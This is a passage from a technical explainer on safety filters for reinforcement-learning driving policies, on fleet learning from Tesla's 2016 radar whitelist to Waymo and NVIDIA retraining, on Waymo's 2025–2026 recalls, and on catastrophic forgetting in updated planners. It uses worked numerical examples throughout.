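| −5 | 9.50 | 14.03 | 5.00 | yes |

If the policy commands a constant speed, the filter makes the car brake at about 2.5 m/s² instead. If the obstacle were 60 metres away, h would be 50, and holding the speed would reduce it only to 49. The filter would not intervene, because 49 is well above the required 45. As h approaches zero, the required braking approaches the full 5 m/s².

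The value of ρ determines how early the filter acts. With ρ = 0, the car in the table could hold its speed and brake only at the last moment. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies a similar choice for uncrewed aircraft. A supervisor that takes over too readily is safe but inefficient, while one that waits too long lets the aircraft leave its safe envelope. The supervisor's fallback cuts the thrust and opens a parachute, so an unnecessary intervention ends the flight.

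### How predictive control replaces an unsafe action

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model of the vehicle to plan a sequence of commands over a short horizon. It carries out only the first command, then plans again from the new state. In SOAR-Flow, the policy proposes a nearby point to aim for, and an MPC tracker works out the steering and speed commands. In the simulated version, the point can be up to 10 metres ahead and up to 3.7 metres to either side.

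Before the vehicle moves, the filter simulates the tracker driving the vehicle toward the proposed point. It checks the barrier condition at every step of the prediction, along with the limits on steering and acceleration. The predicted path must also end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. Otherwise, a plan could meet every condition within the horizon and still end at full speed a metre from a wall. If the proposed point fails, the filter searches for one that passes, such as a point that leads round an obstacle.

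This search can fail. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar controller that searches in up to two stages. It first looks for any sequence of later actions that would keep the vehicle safe after the policy's action. If none exists, it discards the policy's action and looks for a sequence that is safe from the start. If the second search also fails, a violation is unavoidable according to the model. The controller has a few steps' warning, but MPC can only return the least bad plan it finds.

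### What a policy learns from corrected driving

A filter changes the data that the policy learns from. Suppose the policy steers toward an obstacle, the filter steers the vehicle around it, and the vehicle receives a high reward. If the software pairs that reward with the action the policy chose, the critic (the network that estimates future reward) learns to predict high reward for steering toward obstacles.

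Engineers can instead treat the filter as part of the vehicle's environment. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why this slows learning. If the filter changes steering commands of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 to 0.5, all three earn the same reward. The critic then gives the policy no gradient that would move it away from any of them.

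SOAR-Flow stores both the proposed and the executed action, and trains its critic on the executed one. When estimating later rewards, it passes the policy's next action through the filter. The critic therefore estimates the value of driving with the filter on, and does not attribute rewards to proposed actions that the vehicle never took.

Even with an accurate critic, the policy can come to rely on the filter's corrections. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) acknowledges that a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, but proves that filtering need not lower the best achievable performance if the same filter stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter in place, so the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoids unnecessary overrides.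 *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward and trains the policy through the filter. The earlier *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested this kind of training on a small quadrotor and justifies it by arguing that the policy should learn on the system it will later control.

These arguments hold as long as the filter works. But if a policy relies on its filter and the filter misses an obstacle, the vehicle has no second defence. Zhou and colleagues add that frequent switching between a policy and a safety controller can cause undesirable behaviour and reduce performance.

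### How SOAR-Flow reduces reliance on the filter

The policy in SOAR-Flow is a *flow* network, which gradually transforms random numbers into an action. Different random numbers can produce different actions in the same situation, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. When the filter changes an action, training moves the policy's output for the same random numbers towards the corrected action. Zhou and colleagues had earlier used a safety controller's interventions as training data for the same purpose.

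Copying corrections does not teach the policy to avoid trouble early. Li and colleagues therefore train another network to predict how much the vehicle will need the filter:

P = (1 − γ) × expected sum of γᵏιₖ over future steps k

ιₖ is 1 if the filter changes the action k steps from now and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a correction now adds 0.1 to P, and a correction ten steps later adds 0.035. If the filter corrects every action, P = 1. Training favours actions with a low P, so the policy can learn to slow down or move over before any action becomes unsafe.

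The filter's corrections are feasible but may not be the best way to drive the whole course. The weight λ given to both kinds of guidance therefore changes with the average prediction P̄:

λ_new = λ + η(P̄ − κλ)

The software also keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. If the predicted need for corrections disappears, the κλ term shrinks λ towards zero, much as leakage shrinks a parameter in adaptive control. The policy can then look for higher rewards than the filter's choices would earn, while the filter stays on.

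Another part of the method keeps online learning from degrading skills the policy already has. A critic tends to overestimate the value of actions it has little data about, so *conservative* training pushes those estimates down. If it pushes them too far, the critic undervalues driving that already worked. An existing method, Cal-QL, stops pushing once the estimate Q falls to b, the return the vehicle obtained from that state. Li and colleagues make the stop gradual by multiplying the push by Φ((Q − b)/σ), where σ is the predicted spread of returns and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The push is at 50% of its full strength when Q equals b, 84% when Q is one σ above b, and 16% when Q is one σ below.

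Li and colleagues tested each part in a driving simulator, with a million steps of online training and five training runs per version:

| Version | Average return | Safe successes with the filter off | Corrections with the filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no online learning | 309.1 | 70.0% | 3.33% |
| Flow-Q-only, a value-learning baseline | 278.2 | 42.0% | 37.11% |
| SOAR-Flow without corrective learning | 335.8 | 86.4% | 4.98% |
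| SOAR-Flow without the predictor | 341.6 | 91.6% | 1.98% |
| SOAR-Flow without calibration | 338.0 | 92.0% | 2.50% |
| Full SOAR-Flow | 352.3 | 100.0% | 0.72% |

Flow-Q-only became worse than the policy it started from, and its need for corrections rose elevenfold. An engineer who watched only for crashes could miss much of such a decline while the filter was on, so the correction rate is worth monitoring too.

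The simulated evaluation used the same 20 road layouts as the online training, so it doesn't show how well the policies would handle new ones. The filter was also imperfect, since even full SOAR-Flow accumulated a small safety cost during training, 0.18 on average.

### The tests on the vehicle

For the demonstrations, a person drove the real vehicle round obstacles, 12 times on each side. The first online task blocked one of these routes. In the second, the vehicle drove a figure-of-eight round two obstacles, so it had to leave the first turn in a good position for the next. One policy learned both tasks. The final test combined a 90-degree bend with two obstacles, a layout deliberately kept out of the demonstrations, online training, tuning and choice of the final policy.

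Li and colleagues compared SOAR-Flow with a fixed controller that used the barrier conditions and MPC without any learning, with the pretrained policy, and with Gaussian-DSAC, another online RL method:

| Controller | Blocked route: success | Blocked route: corrections | Figure-of-eight: success | Figure-of-eight: time | Unseen corner: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed barrier controller | 100% | not applicable | 95% | 16.72 s | 85% |
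| Pretrained policy | 85% | 4.31% | 65% | 18.21 s | 55% |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 95% | 2.46% | 90% | 15.96 s | 90% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 0.68% | 100% | 15.36 s | 95% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials. A trial counts as a success if the vehicle arrived without colliding, leaving the road or incurring any other safety cost. The learned policies ran without barrier corrections in these trials, although the MPC tracker still did the steering. The correction rates come from separate runs with the filter on.

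Online learning clearly helped on the unseen corner, where SOAR-Flow succeeded in 19 trials and the pretrained policy in 11. If the two were equally good and the trials independent, a gap this large in SOAR-Flow's favour would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The evidence that SOAR-Flow beats the fixed controller is much weaker, because a lead as large as 19 successes to 17 would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

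In one cornering trial, the fixed controller touched the second obstacle even though it was enforcing the barrier conditions. At least one assumption behind those conditions must therefore have failed, and the course had only two obstacles and no traffic.

### A supervisor for a small racing car

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a one-tenth-scale racing car without demonstrations. Its policy started with random parameters, like that of Wayve's Twizy, and controlled only the steering, while the speed stayed at 2 m/s. It learned in about 800 steps, or two laps, which took 10 minutes because the car stopped after every 20 steps to train.

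Before the first lap, the researchers calculated a *viability kernel*, the set of positions and headings from which the car can always stay on the track. They divided the map into squares 2.5 centimetres wide and the headings into 41 directions, and each combination of square and heading is a state. The calculation starts with every state on the track and removes those from which all nine steering angles lead outside the set. This may leave other states with no way to stay inside, so the calculation repeats until it removes no more states.

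During driving, the supervisor predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to. If that state is outside the kernel, a conventional controller steers towards the centreline instead. The intervention gives a reward of −1, the only reward in the method, and ends the episode, so the policy gets no credit for what the supervisor does next. But a car that controlled its own speed could avoid every penalty by standing still, so this reward would not be enough on a road.

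The supervisor prevented crashes throughout training, and the team removed it for the tests. The car then lapped the track in 32.5 seconds, compared with 35.5 for a policy trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. The simulator policy also had a different reward, based on progress along the track, so training on the real car may not explain the whole difference. In separate simulated tests on a model of the Monaco circuit, conventionally trained policies completed 70% of laps. Policies trained with the supervisor completed 95%, so crash-free training can still produce a policy that crashes without its supervisor.

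The guarantee is also incomplete because the kernel shows only that at least one safe steering angle exists, while the supervisor uses the angle chosen by the centreline controller, which could be a different one.

### Blending with a safe controller

Cao and colleagues avoid the sudden switch between policy and fallback. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the policy's action with that of a safe controller:

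executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action

In this method, λ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

The method learns the number p along with the policy, and a larger p makes the safe controller intervene later. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.38 with p = 1 and 0.08 with p = 5. The random exploration in the policy's actions is also multiplied by 1 − λ, so the vehicle explores less near danger. Because the policy still influences the blended action, the critic's gradient can still train it, except at the boundary, where λ is 1.

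Cao and colleagues tested blending on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated quadrotor, but not on a car. They first compared it with switching on a simulated cart. The safe controller pulled the cart towards the centre, while the task rewarded a position 10 or 20 centimetres away. With switching, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors grew quickly. With blending, the policy's dependence on the safe controller kept falling. The policy also improved while learning online on a real cart. On the quadrotor, AutoSafe had no safety violations in five runs, while switching averaged 50 per run.

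On roads, blending two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. Suppose the policy outputs a steering command of −0.5 to pass an obstacle on the left, and the safe controller outputs +0.5 to pass it on the right. At λ = 0.5 the blended command is zero, and the car drives straight at the obstacle. AutoSafe gives the safe controller full control at the boundary, so the guarantee depends on that controller still being able to recover from there.

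### Restricting the updates themselves

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) objects that a filter may hide the loss of safe behaviour without preventing it. The paper's method, SafeAdapt, limits the policy's parameters instead of its actions. It starts with a safe policy and a complete list of the actions that are unsafe in each state. It then calculates a box around the policy's parameters, such that any policy with parameters inside it chooses a safe action in every listed state. Projection, as in adaptive controllers, keeps the parameters inside the box after each training step.

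The method passes ranges of parameter values through the network to calculate the lowest total probability that the safe actions could receive under any policy in the box. If a state has M safe actions and this total exceeds M/(1 + M), the most probable action must be safe for every policy in the box. For example, if two safe actions have a total probability above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions share less than 1/3.

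This calculation covers the combined effect of changes to many weights, which separate limits on each weight would miss. But it becomes more pessimistic in deeper networks, so the box may be too small for useful learning.

SafeAdapt was tested on Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid with holes. A policy was trained on one arrangement of holes, adapted to another, and then tested on the first again. After unrestricted learning, its paths on the old grid were safe 10% of the time. With a penalty on changes to important parameters, the figure was 60%, and with SafeAdapt it was 100%. All three methods learned the new grid, but SafeAdapt's proof covers only the old one. If a car adapted to a new town this way, the proof would still cover the town it had left, but not the new one.

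### What each guarantee assumes

| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR-Flow | The barrier function stays above a calculable limit at each control step | Safe starting state; an allowed action always exists; model error has a known bound |
| Racing-car supervisor | The car stays on the track during training | Accurate map, position and vehicle model; constant speed |
| AutoSafe | The safe controller keeps the system within a safe region | The controller and its region, calculated from a linear model, are valid for the real system |
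| SafeAdapt | Every updated policy chooses safe actions on the original task | A finite set of states with at least one safe action each; correct labels; a safe starting policy; the policy always takes its most probable action |

A wet road breaks the guarantee in the braking example. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The filter calculates that 5 metres will be left over and commands gentle braking. Even with maximum braking from the moment of detection, the car would hit the obstacle at 3.2 m/s.

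The theorem behind SOAR-Flow allows for some error in the model. If the error lowers h by at most ε per step, then after t steps

h_t ≥ ρᵗh₀ − ε(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 2 centimetres, h can eventually fall to 20 centimetres below zero, and an engineer could add a margin of that size. But this requires knowing ε for every road surface and load, and improving the policy does not provide that information. SafeAdapt can work without a complete model of the dynamics, but its labels still depend on the dynamics. For example, whether holding speed 15 metres from an obstacle counts as unsafe depends on how well the car can brake.

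A missed object is a more basic problem, because the filter has no barrier function for an object the sensors haven't detected. The policy in the vehicle tests received obstacle distances as input, so it would probably miss the object too. The guarantee also fails when an object is detected late. If a pedestrian steps out 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, h drops to −4 and the car is no longer in a safe starting state. Even with full braking on a dry road, it hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s.

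The filter must also predict how other road users will move. Suppose the obstacle 15 metres ahead is a cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s. The car needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop, during which the cyclist covers another 10 metres. A barrier function for stationary obstacles gives a margin of 5 metres, but the car and cyclist would collide before the car stopped. Engineers can include predicted movements in the barrier function, but the guarantee then depends on those predictions. If engineers assume that every driver and pedestrian will move in the most dangerous way, the filter may find no allowed action in dense traffic. Cao and colleagues name moving obstacles as a limitation, although they report additional simulations in which the safe region adapted to changing obstacles.

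All four designs worked in settings much simpler than a public road. The racing car drove alone on a mapped track at or slightly above walking pace, and Li and colleagues' vehicle met only obstacles. The methods that list states in advance also quickly become impractical. At the racing car's resolution, an area 100 metres square has 656 million combinations of position and heading. Adding the position of a single pedestrian at the same resolution multiplies that number by 16 million.

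## Fleet learning from Tesla's 2016 braking list to robotaxi retraining

The test vehicles that learned behind a safety filter learned only from their own driving. In September 2016 Tesla described a way for its cars to learn from one another by sharing a list of places where a radar echo should not trigger braking.

### Tesla's list of harmless objects

Tesla's cars had carried radar since October 2014, but only to support the camera. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced that radar would be able to trigger braking even if the camera detected nothing. The main obstacle was false alarms. Metal reflects radar like a mirror, and the hollow bottom of a drinks can may look like a large, solid object. The new software compared snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart to work out which echoes were real and whether the objects were moving.

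This didn't solve the problem of bridges and overhead signs. Where a road dips under a bridge, the deck can be level with an approaching car, so the radar shows a large stationary object straight ahead. Maps and GPS heights were too inaccurate to show that the car would pass underneath. By the time the slope of the road changed, it would be too late to brake for a real obstacle.

Tesla planned to collect the missing information from its customers' driving before it let the radar trigger braking. Fortune (2016) also reported that the cars would at first only record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, without behaving differently. Each car's computer would work out when it would have braked, compare this with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, with or without Autopilot (Tesla's driver assistance), the object and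 its coordinates would go on the list, which Tesla called a whitelist.

The car would begin braking mildly once the data showed that false alarms would be rare. It would brake harder as the system's confidence rose, reaching full force at about 99.99% certainty of a collision. If that estimate were accurate, about one full-force stop in 10,000 would be a mistake.

Tesla's braking list allowed fleet learning without any change to a neural network. New entries could change how the braking program behaved at particular places while the program itself stayed the same. An engineer can read an entry, check it against the road and delete it.

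### What a wrong entry would do

Suppose a builder leaves a skip half in the right-hand lane, just after a bend, and drivers see it and steer round it. Each car records that the radar would have braked, the driver didn't brake, and nothing happened, which counts as evidence that the skip is harmless. If "several" means three, the third car puts the skip on the list. Every later Tesla then ignores the skip's radar echo, including one that arrives in fog with an inattentive driver, when radar braking would have been most useful.

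Requiring more cars to pass before adding an entry protects against random errors, but not against the error caused by the skip. If each pass independently had a 1% chance of producing a misleading record, the chance of three misleading records in three passes would be one in a million. But the same skip affects the records from all three cars, so the chance of a wrong entry is close to the chance that somebody leaves a skip there. Tesla could exclude cars that swerved, but it would need a rule to tell a swerve from ordinary steering in a bend.

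A wrong entry could also stay on the list for a long time, because most drivers would keep steering round the skip and their records would keep confirming the entry until somebody braked hard or crashed. Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes* noted that the scheme assumed "the roads stay the same". An expiry date on each entry would limit how long an error lasted, but the fleet would then have to relearn every bridge each time its entry expired.

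Even if a sign is correctly listed as harmless, the software might discard the radar echo of a lorry broken down beneath it, unless the list separates echoes precisely by position and height. Thousands of safe passes are evidence only that the sign itself is harmless. If the software did discard the lorry's echo, only the camera could trigger braking.

### How companies find the events worth learning from

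By 2025 and 2026, robotaxi companies were retraining whole driving systems on fleet experience. The process still starts with choosing events. Tesla's 2016 method compared the software with a human driver, but a robotaxi has none. Waymo instead uses the Critic, the program that looks for poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo says the Critic examines millions of road miles a week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles, for anything from a broken traffic law to uncomfortable braking. Engineers can then concentrate on the hardest cases.

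The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai lets its software choose more of the data. According to the trade publication Verdict, the company's training platform, PonyWorld 2.0, has a "structured intention layer" that represents the reasons for the driving system's decisions. The platform looks for situations in which the outcome did not match the objective, then assigns human teams to go out and record more examples.

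The two methods can miss different failures. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, plans to drive through it and does so without incident, comparing the outcome with the intention may reveal nothing wrong, because the two match. Waymo says it has a separate Critic because the driving system would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic can also miss a closed lane if nobody has tuned it to recognise one.

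The selected recordings go to a data centre, where people or programs label them, for example with the path the car should have taken. For RL, engineers need a scene in which the policy can try several paths. Waymo trains large "teacher" models and uses them to train smaller "student" models that fit on the car's computer. Engineers have to test the student separately because it drives the car and may fail to reproduce something the teacher does well.

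Pony.ai calls this a "self-improving approach", and Verdict reports that PonyWorld 2.0 is in use across the driverless fleet. Verdict describes central retraining, with human teams collecting the data. Neither this account nor the 2026 accounts from Waymo and NVIDIA describe a production car that changes its driving network on board.

### Reinforcement learning in a simulator that reacts

Labelled recordings contain few examples of how to recover from the policy's own mistakes. A closed-loop simulator can supply these examples without the human labels that Ross and colleagues needed for every frame.

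NVIDIA has published a complete workflow for this kind of training. Its software AlpaGym connects a driving simulator, AlpaSim, to a training program. The example policy is Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter network that NVIDIA had already trained on recorded driving. Each scene takes up 1.5 gigabytes and the full set about 1.5 terabytes, so there are roughly 1,000 scenes.

An engineer begins by choosing the reward. NVIDIA suggests a simple one:

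reward = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

The last term weakly pulls the policy back towards what the human driver did. AlpaGym then gets drives from the simulator, calculates their rewards, updates the policy and repeats.

The default algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It lets the policy attempt the same scene several times and compares the attempts with one another. In its standard form, each attempt receives an *advantage*:

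advantage = (reward − average reward of the group)/standard deviation of the group

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1 and the policy makes four attempts to pass a parked van. Leaving out the small distance term, the results might be:

| Attempt | Progress | Reward | Advantage |
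|---|---|---|---|
| Passes smoothly | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.62 |
| Passes slowly | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.58 |
| Stops behind the van | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.53 |
| Hits the van | 0.6 | −9.4 | −1.73 |

The collision's reward is so far below the others that training encourages the three safe attempts almost equally. Once the policy has stopped hitting the van, the fourth attempt might also end in a stop. The advantages then become +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, and training discourages the stop it encouraged before. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene. A simulator full of easy drives is therefore of little use, which is why the difficult events that the fleet sends back are valuable.

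GRPO has no critic network whose estimates feed into its own targets, so the runaway growth described by van Hasselt and colleagues cannot arise in the same way. But AlpaGym keeps simulating while it trains, so some drives come from slightly older weights than the ones it is updating. NVIDIA lists this gap among the signals engineers should watch.

The reward also subtracts 10 for a collision. A policy that completes 19 scenes in 20 and crashes halfway through the other earns an average reward of (19 × 1 + 0.5 − 10)/20, or 0.475, while a car that never moves earns about zero. Avoiding the crash would earn more, so training continues to discourage collisions. But a policy can earn a respectable average with a crash rate that no company would accept on a road, so engineers have to examine the collisions separately. NVIDIA recommends adding further reward terms for the failures that appear in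 the simulated drives.

Finally, the engineer converts the trained network into a format the simulator can run and checks it on a representative scene. NVIDIA also advises choosing between versions by testing them on scenarios kept out of training. These steps protect against a policy that has memorised its training scenes, but not against a fault in the simulator. If simulated drivers always make room for a merging car, the policy may learn to push in, and it will still do well in simulated tests.

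### Staged release, rollback and the school buses

Before release, a company runs the new version through stored situations to look for regressions. Pony.ai says that a fleet growing from hundreds to thousands of vehicles needs "non-regressive" improvement, which is a goal rather than a test result. In a *staged release*, the company installs the new version on some cars first and on the rest later. If the new version does worse, the company can reinstall the old one, which is called a *rollback*.

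A 2025 Waymo software release shows what such a process can miss. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the fault. Waymo's software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

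After the engineers changed how the software predicted others' behaviour, the car mishandled a situation in a way that the old version had not. The report doesn't state whether the new method came from retraining a network on fleet data, and it gives no sign that any car changed its own software.

Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September, about four weeks after its first release date. The first known event followed on 22 September. By 14 November, police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour in a fleet of 3,067 cars, or about one for every 13,000 car-days of driving. At this rate, a first stage with 100 cars running for two weeks would have had only a 10% chance of producing a citation. The chance of noticing the fault would have been higher, because not every event led to a citation, but a small first stage is suited to finding common faults rather than rare ones.

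In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and traced the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, which it installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. The report doesn't mention a rollback. Returning to the earlier software would have removed the release's other improvements along with the fault. It also could have shortened only the delay after Waymo decided to act. That decision came 38 days after the first known event, and the first cars were corrected six days later.

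The correction did not end the violations. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating an incident of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, and similar ones there. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA also wants to find out whether the later incidents had a different cause.

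### Waymo's recalls over floods and roadworks

Two recalls in the first half of 2026 show how a company can restrict its cars while it works on new software. On 20 April, a Waymo car without passengers reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its whole fleet of 3,791 cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

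These restrictions changed where the cars drove but didn't improve how they handled water. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days after the event, and on 6 May the company was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA reminded Waymo by letter that it had to describe that remedy in an amended report. The restrictions may also have been too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

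The other recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

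Waymo then released new software between 16 and 29 June. It recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned roadworks and let its remote staff help more when a car entered a zone. Freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction.

The improvement was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway operations across the country. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars.

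| Problem | First event in the recall | Interim restriction | New software | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 5–17 November 2025 | Most reported violations came after the update |
| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits in April and again from 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Weather and map limits the same day | In development on 6 May | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May |
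| Closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 or later | Freeway operations stopped in November | In development in late November | None reported by 30 November |

Rivers reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. Another recall filed the same day followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals at a junction before something briefly hid the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. A recall date can therefore be a poor guide to when the cars' software changed.

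The reports describe faults in software that Waymo installed across its fleet, so none of these failures is evidence of a car learning badly on the road. The reports do not state whether the repairs involved retraining a network, editing a rule or both. They show that a company can restrict its cars within a day, but in the two completed cases the software repair came six to eleven weeks after the first event.

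As with Tesla's list, changes to stored map information can alter a car's behaviour between two trips even if every weight in its network is frozen. Waymo says its mapping system updates the cars' maps continuously, and the flood recall shows that a map change can alter where the fleet drives on the day of an event.

### Why behaviour can still shift between releases

Selecting events makes training more efficient, but it also distorts how often the network sees each situation. Suppose a few cones at the roadside mean a closed lane 1% of the time, but after a series of incidents, engineers collect so many closures that half of the training examples with cones show one. A network that learns this frequency will treat an ambiguous view as a closure half the time, and the car will slow for cones beside an open lane.

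Engineers can correct the frequencies by weighting each example by its category's share on the road divided by that category's share in the training set. Closures then get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and open lanes 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. But each closure then counts about a hundredth as much as an open lane, and the network may again learn too little from the cases engineers collected. They have to choose a compromise, and changing it in the next release can change how the car drives past ordinary cones.

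Retraining can also affect situations that have no obvious connection with the new data, because a network uses the same parameters for many tasks. For example, a policy might slow down when w × (amount of orange near the lane) exceeds 0.5. With w = 0.4, the car drives into a closure where the amount of orange is 1. Retraining raises w to 0.9, and the car now slows for the closure. It also slows for a parked lorry with the same amount of orange paint, which it used to pass normally. A real network combines millions of features and can learn to tell the two apart, but only if doing so improves its performance on the training data.

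Waymo has moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, which it says make better use of large datasets. Because these models share more parameters, training on one situation can improve behaviour in many others. Unwanted changes can probably also affect more situations, so engineers cannot limit regression tests to the one they set out to fix.

Cars running the same software release tend to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones is little evidence that the next driver will. In November, three Waymo cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. If one car misreads a scene, the next car with that release will probably misread it too, until somebody closes the route or changes the software.

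Waymo adds a separate onboard validation layer, which checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. This helps when the layer can detect the danger in a plan. An unrecognised lane closure could get past both the driving system and the layer, and since every car carries the same layer, the whole fleet shares its weaknesses too. Keeping part of the fleet on an older release would limit how far a new fault spreads, but those cars would still have the faults that the new release has repaired.

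## Repeated updates to a deployed driving planner

Robotaxi companies publish little about how often retraining damages skills unrelated to the new data. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured this on two research planners. They updated each planner seven times in a row, each time on a different group of recorded scenes, and compared the results with the original planner. In the main experiments, no update measurably improved the driving over the original, and in some runs the driving score fell by more than half.

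### Forgetting in a planner with two weights

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of an old skill when a network trains on new examples that don't exercise it. Take a planner that calculates its braking, in m/s², as

braking = w₁ × (pedestrian at the kerb) + w₂ × (parked van)

where each bracket is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. The correct braking for a pedestrian is 1 m/s², with or without a van. The planner learned from scenes in which the pedestrian always stood beside a van, and it settled on w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. It therefore brakes correctly in those scenes but only half as hard as it should for a pedestrian alone.

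Now engineers train it on scenes with a pedestrian and no van. Training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on these scenes. The planner handles the new scenes perfectly but brakes at 1.5 m/s² when there is a van.

| Update | w₁ | w₂ | Braking, pedestrian alone | Braking, pedestrian and van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New scenes only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
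| New scenes with replay | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New scenes with gradient projection | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Replay* mixes stored samples of the old scenes into the new training data. Only the weights 1 and 0 fit both kinds of scene, so training converges to them.

*Gradient projection* changes the direction of each update instead. Training on the new scenes pushes the weights (w₁, w₂) in the direction (1, 0), while the old scene has the inputs (1, 1). Subtracting the part of the push that lies along the old inputs gives

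(1, 0) − ½ × (1, 1) = (½, −½)

A step in this direction raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount, so their sum, which is the braking in the old scene, stays at 1. The engineers need to store only the protected directions, not the scenes. But each protected direction leaves fewer directions in which the weights can change. With two weights, protecting a second old scene with different inputs would leave the planner unable to learn anything more.

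### How the two planners learned

Li and colleagues tested four ways of updating a planner. *Full fine-tuning* continues training with every weight free to change. The other three use *adapters*, small networks added inside the original one, whose own weights stay frozen. An adapter takes the signal h inside a layer, compresses it to 16 numbers, expands it again and adds the result:

h_new = h + U·g(D·h)

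D and U are the adapter's trainable weights, and g is a simple non-linear function. U starts at zero, so the planner at first drives exactly as before. The adapters have about 1.6% as many weights as the first planner and 0.6% as many as the second. They can still cause forgetting, because scenes from every group pass through the same adapters.

One version trains the adapters without further protection. Another adds replay, with 512 stored samples from each completed group. The last adds gradient projection, which protects old behaviour only partly. It stores at most 16 protected directions on each side of an adapter and reaches that limit early. The optimiser, the program that applies the updates, also rescales each weight's change separately. If it doubled the first number in the example, the step would become (1, −½) and the braking in the old scene would change. In one run that the team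 traced, this rescaling put about 10% of the update to D into the protected directions. Neither replay nor projection comes with a proof, unlike SafeAdapt's certified box of safe parameters.

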